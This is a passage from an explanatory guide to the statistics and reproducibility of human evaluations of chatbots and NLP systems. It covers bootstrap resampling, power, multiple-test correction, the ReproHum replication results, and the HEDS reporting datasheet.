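Suppose the true difference between the chatbots varies from question to question with a variance of 1, and the raters' differences on one question vary around it with a further variance of 1. The standard error of the average difference, which is its typical error, depends on how the evaluator counts:

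- 300 independent ratings: √(2/300) = 0.08
- 100 questions with three ratings each: √(1/100 + 1/300) = 0.12

A lead of 0.2 points looks significant with the first figure (p = 0.01) but not with the second, which is correct (p = 0.08).

Evaluators can avoid the mistake without estimating any variances, by resampling whole prompts. This is a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
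2. For each question drawn, keep all the ratings of both chatbots' answers.
3. Calculate the difference on each aspect and in the weighted total.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The same procedure shows how uncertain the totals are. If the variances above apply to every aspect, A's margin of 0.04 with the 0.6 weighting has a standard error of at least 0.08, so chance could easily explain it. The standard error of B's 0.13 margin with equal weights ranges from 0.07 if differences on the three aspects are unrelated to 0.12 if they rise and fall together. A strong halo effect would push it toward 0.12, which could make B's win uncertain too.

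Sometimes the unit to resample is larger than a prompt. In *Video2World* (2026), three people compared interactive worlds that ten systems had built from videos. They made 243 judgements, but the comparisons came from only 39 source videos. The researchers therefore resampled whole videos, with all their judgements, and recalculated the ten systems' ratings each time. They did not resample the raters, so the intervals don't show how much the result might have changed with another three people. This omission matters because all three raters agreed on the direction of the preference in only 31 of 81 comparisons.

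Raters carry habits from one output to the next, such as favouring one model's style. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), simulations that kept track of each rater across items gave higher p-values than simulations that drew new raters for every item. On the DICES safety conversations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 by one measure. A mixed-effects model, a kind of regression with separate terms for prompts and raters, can account for the effects of both.

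### Too few prompts

The number of prompts limits how small a difference an evaluation can detect. If *d* is the difference and *v* is the variance of the average difference on a single prompt, the evaluator needs about

7.85 × *v* / *d*²

prompts for an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. This chance is called the power of the test. With the variances above, *v* is 1 + 1/3 with three raters and 1 + 1/10 with ten.

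| True difference | Prompts needed, three raters | Prompts needed, ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 17 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 117 | 96 |
| 0.2 | 262 | 216 |
| 0.1 | 1,047 | 864 |

Halving the difference quadruples the work. More raters help only a little here, because the example leaves out raters' preferences for particular models.

Most published evaluations are small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 comparisons between a new model and its best rival, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 outputs or fewer. The researchers also simulated evaluations, using the variation they found in several large sets of ratings. Under conditions typical of most of those datasets, the most common design, with three raters and 100 outputs, was likely to detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more on a five-point scale. B's lead on clarity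 is just large enough to meet that threshold, but A's lead on correctness is too small. The simulations give more pessimistic results than the table above, partly because they allow raters to favour different models.

A later analysis, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), found similar problems in human evaluation of news summaries. When two systems differed by only 1 to 2 points on an automatic score, human evaluation had a statistical power of about 20% with 100 summaries and 50% with 500.

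A small test can also exaggerate the differences it finds. Suppose A's true lead on safety is 0.1 points and the standard error is 0.12, as in a test with 100 questions. The observed lead has to be at least 0.23 to be significant, so every significant lead will be more than twice the true one. The chance of a significant result is about 14%. A reader who sees only the published significant results would think the models differed far more than they do.

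### Testing many aspects

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. With ten independent tests of such models, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparing every pair of five models on four aspects takes 40 tests.

Holm's method corrects for running many tests. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/*m*, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. At the first failure, the evaluator stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less, even if the tests are related, as they will be when one impression affects several ratings.

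With a standard error of 0.12 on each aspect, the two chatbots give these results:

| Aspect | Difference | p-value | Limit with 3 tests | Limit with 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | B leads by 0.8 | below 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Correctness | A leads by 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.0056 |
| Safety | A leads by 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.00625 |

A's lead on correctness is significant if the evaluator tested only these three aspects, but not if they tested seven more, all with larger p-values. The evaluator therefore has to count every test, including those left out of the published report. An evaluator who cares mainly about correctness can name it in advance as the main aspect and test it alone at the 5% level, treating results on the other aspects as possible differences to investigate further.

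### How many evaluations can be repeated

A confidence interval accounts for a different draw of prompts, but not for a faulty script or for new raters who read the instructions differently. The most direct way to check whether a result is reproducible is to repeat the evaluation. The ReproHum project set out to repeat published human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP) with the help of about 20 research groups.

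Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how they looked for suitable experiments from 2018 to 2022 in a leading conference and journal:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Reported a human evaluation that the project could afford and find raters for | 116 |
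| Authors replied to emails | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| Every listed detail known for at least one experiment | 15 |

Of the 116 papers, 59 were unclear about how many people took part, and 37 didn't report what kind of people they were. Most often, authors who replied but couldn't help had left the university job where they did the work, and nobody had kept the files.

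Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimate in a companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, that outsiders could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information and about 20% with the authors' help. They checked the first figure on 20 other randomly chosen papers and again got 5%, or one paper. In that sample, the definitions shown to raters were clear for only 5 of 26 experiments. The estimates don't show that the other evaluations were wrong. Some authors who never replied may have had everything in order, but readers can't tell.

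### Flaws in the experiments that remained

The project chose six experiments to start with. The first report found flaws in five of them. By the time of Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, closer checks had found flaws in all six. The examples are ordinary mistakes:

- A program counted at most one error per sentence, because each new error overwrote the last.
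- A published script would have shown raters one system's outputs twice and another's never. (Its authors said that the mistake got in after the experiment, when they tidied the code.)
- Raters had to type a list of scores separated by commas, one for each sentence, and some entered two scores for three sentences.
- One team kept only the ratings of the participant it considered most experienced.
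- A paper reported 50 test inputs for each of two conditions when there had been 25.

These experiments came from researchers willing to share their files, so there is little reason to think that other evaluations have fewer flaws. But six is a small number, and some of the flaws may not have changed the conclusions. Thomson and colleagues recommend a trial run, a second person to check the code, menus that accept only valid ratings, and written rules, set in advance, for excluding raters. An automatic check for systems with identical sets of outputs would have caught the faulty script in seconds.

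ReproHum's organisers had planned to compare each repeated experiment with the original, but instead they corrected and standardised the experiments, then had two groups run each one. Later they stopped trying to copy every detail, because a good evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences.

### What happened when researchers repeated them

Most of the results come from ReproNLP, a series of public events in which research groups repeated published evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round as "likely the last". All eight new studies in that round came from ReproHum's partners.

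The organisers measure how far scores moved with a number called CV\*. The formula, as set out in *RecourseBench* (2026), which uses the same measure, is

CV\* = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s* / *m*

where *n* is the number of studies, *m* the average of their scores and *s* an unbiased estimate of the scores' standard deviation. ReproNLP multiplies the result by 100. In one experiment, a system's readability fell from 4.71 to 3.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting from the bottom of the scale gives 3.71 and 2.85, with an average of 3.28. With two scores, *s* is 0.886 times the gap between them, or 0.76, so CV\* is 1.125 × 0.76 / 3.28, or 26%. The organisers call values up to about 10 good, from 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

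These are the six experiments that groups repeated for the 2025 round:

| What raters judged | Average CV\* | Pairs of systems in the same order as before |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase is closer in meaning | 4 | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers for children | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning | 30 | 6 of 15 |
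| Overall quality of summaries | 34 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 59 | 1 of 3 |

When the readability evaluation was repeated, all the scores fell but the ranking stayed the same, which is what stricter raters would produce. Such a drop matters only if the scores are compared with a fixed pass mark. In the sentence-rewriting experiment, however, the system that originally scored highest came last in the repeat.

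The worst result was for factual correctness. In each study, two raters judged whether definitions contained errors, and they could look things up online first. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the system with the fewest errors in the original had the most in the repeat. An LLM check gave 25%, 35% and 85%, close to the original. The organisers take this as a sign that the original figures are more accurate and that the second pair of raters may have been unusual. That's plausible, but having an expert reread the disputed definitions would give stronger evidence.

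Earlier rounds also had mixed results. In the repeats from 2020 to 2022, no experiment kept its full ranking of systems, although the rankings on three individual aspects stayed the same. The 2025 experiments covered only one aspect each, which makes an unchanged ranking easier to get, so the two periods don't show a trend. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) had people rank explanations of fact-checking verdicts by how much they covered. The scores varied slightly, but the main conclusions held.

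Of the 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, 8 fell in the good range, 13 in the medium range and 5 in the poor range, according to the organisers' rough limits. Evaluations with more raters and simpler choices tended to do better. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters, 13 scored below 23. Comparisons averaged 16 and direct ratings 23.

These patterns are weak evidence for any single design. The number of raters could fully explain why two experiments in which raters chose the text closer in meaning scored very well, while one that used a slider for a similar question did not. The first two had over 100 raters in each repeat, and the slider experiment had six. The first two also had the same lead researcher. The two worst scores, 85 and 150, came from counting errors or repetitions. CV\* divides by the average, so small differences make it very large when counts are low. If one group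 finds 0.1 errors per text and another finds 0.3, CV\* is about 100.

### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Much of the missing information would have been easy to write down at the time. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, proposed a standard form for doing so, known as HEDS. The current version, described by Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, is an online form with five sections:

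1. The paper, and where to find its data and tools
2. The systems, including their inputs, outputs and languages
3. The sample of outputs, the raters and the design of the experiment
4. Each aspect, with its name, definition, scale and agreement
5. Ethics

The evaluator fills in the fourth section once for every aspect, giving both the name that raters saw and the aspect's standard name in the QCET taxonomy. Version 3.0 splits up several questions that people tended to answer only in part. For example, the old form had one question about the kind of raters, and the new one has separate questions about their expertise, their pay, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any of them were the researchers themselves. It also includes a question about how consistently raters judged the same output twice.

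The form is most useful before the experiment starts. An evaluator who has to enter the statistical power of the sample, or the rule for excluding raters, may notice that they haven't worked it out. Registering the completed form publicly also stops anyone from changing the plan after seeing the results. Filling it in takes what Shimorina and Belz (2022) call "substantial" effort. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) includes 20 of the form's questions, which may be enough for a small study.

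An evaluation can be flawed even when its form is complete. The form can accurately describe a badly worded question, and it won't reveal a bug in the analysis. Evaluators also fill in these forms themselves, and *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reviewers rarely check the answers.

Mei and colleagues also read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts, and checked which of 20 details each one reported. The typical paper reported seven, although the researchers thought that 15 or 16 would apply to most studies. Nearly all the papers (98%) named the aspects and 77% gave the number of raters, but only about half described the instructions. 9% reported statistical measures such as significance, and none had calculated in advance how many outputs it needed. These papers seem to give the number of raters more often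 than those in ReproHum's older sample, though the two projects chose and read papers differently.

Even careful researchers make reporting mistakes. Mei and colleagues give their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% when describing their method but as 73% in a sample paragraph meant to show good reporting.

### What a reader needs

To judge an evaluation, a reader needs at least:

- the exact question, definition and scale for each aspect, preferably with a picture of the screen
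- the versions of the models, the number of outputs from each and how the evaluator chose the prompts
- the number of raters in total and per output, their expertise, training and pay, and what source material they had
- the rules for removing raters or ratings, when the evaluator set them, and how much they removed
- the spread of ratings on each aspect, and agreement before any filtering
- the difference between the models on each aspect, with a confidence interval and the unit that the evaluator resampled
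- every aspect and comparison tested, and the correction used
- any weights or minimum scores, and when the evaluator chose them
- the individual ratings, without raters' names or account numbers, and the code for the analysis

Publishing the individual ratings lets readers check many of the other items. They can try different weights, look for a rater who gave every output a 5, or find that two figures in the paper don't match.

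For the two chatbots, the main result fits in a short paragraph:

> Three tenants rated both chatbots' answers to 100 questions for clarity, and three lawyers rated them for correctness and safety. B scored 0.80 points higher on clarity (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.03), and A scored 0.30 higher on correctness (0.07 to 0.53). A's lead of 0.10 on safety could be chance (−0.13 to 0.33). Neither chatbot gave a dangerous answer, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. B has the higher total if all three aspects are weighted equally. A has the higher total if correctness gets more than 54% of the weight and clarity and safety split the rest equally.
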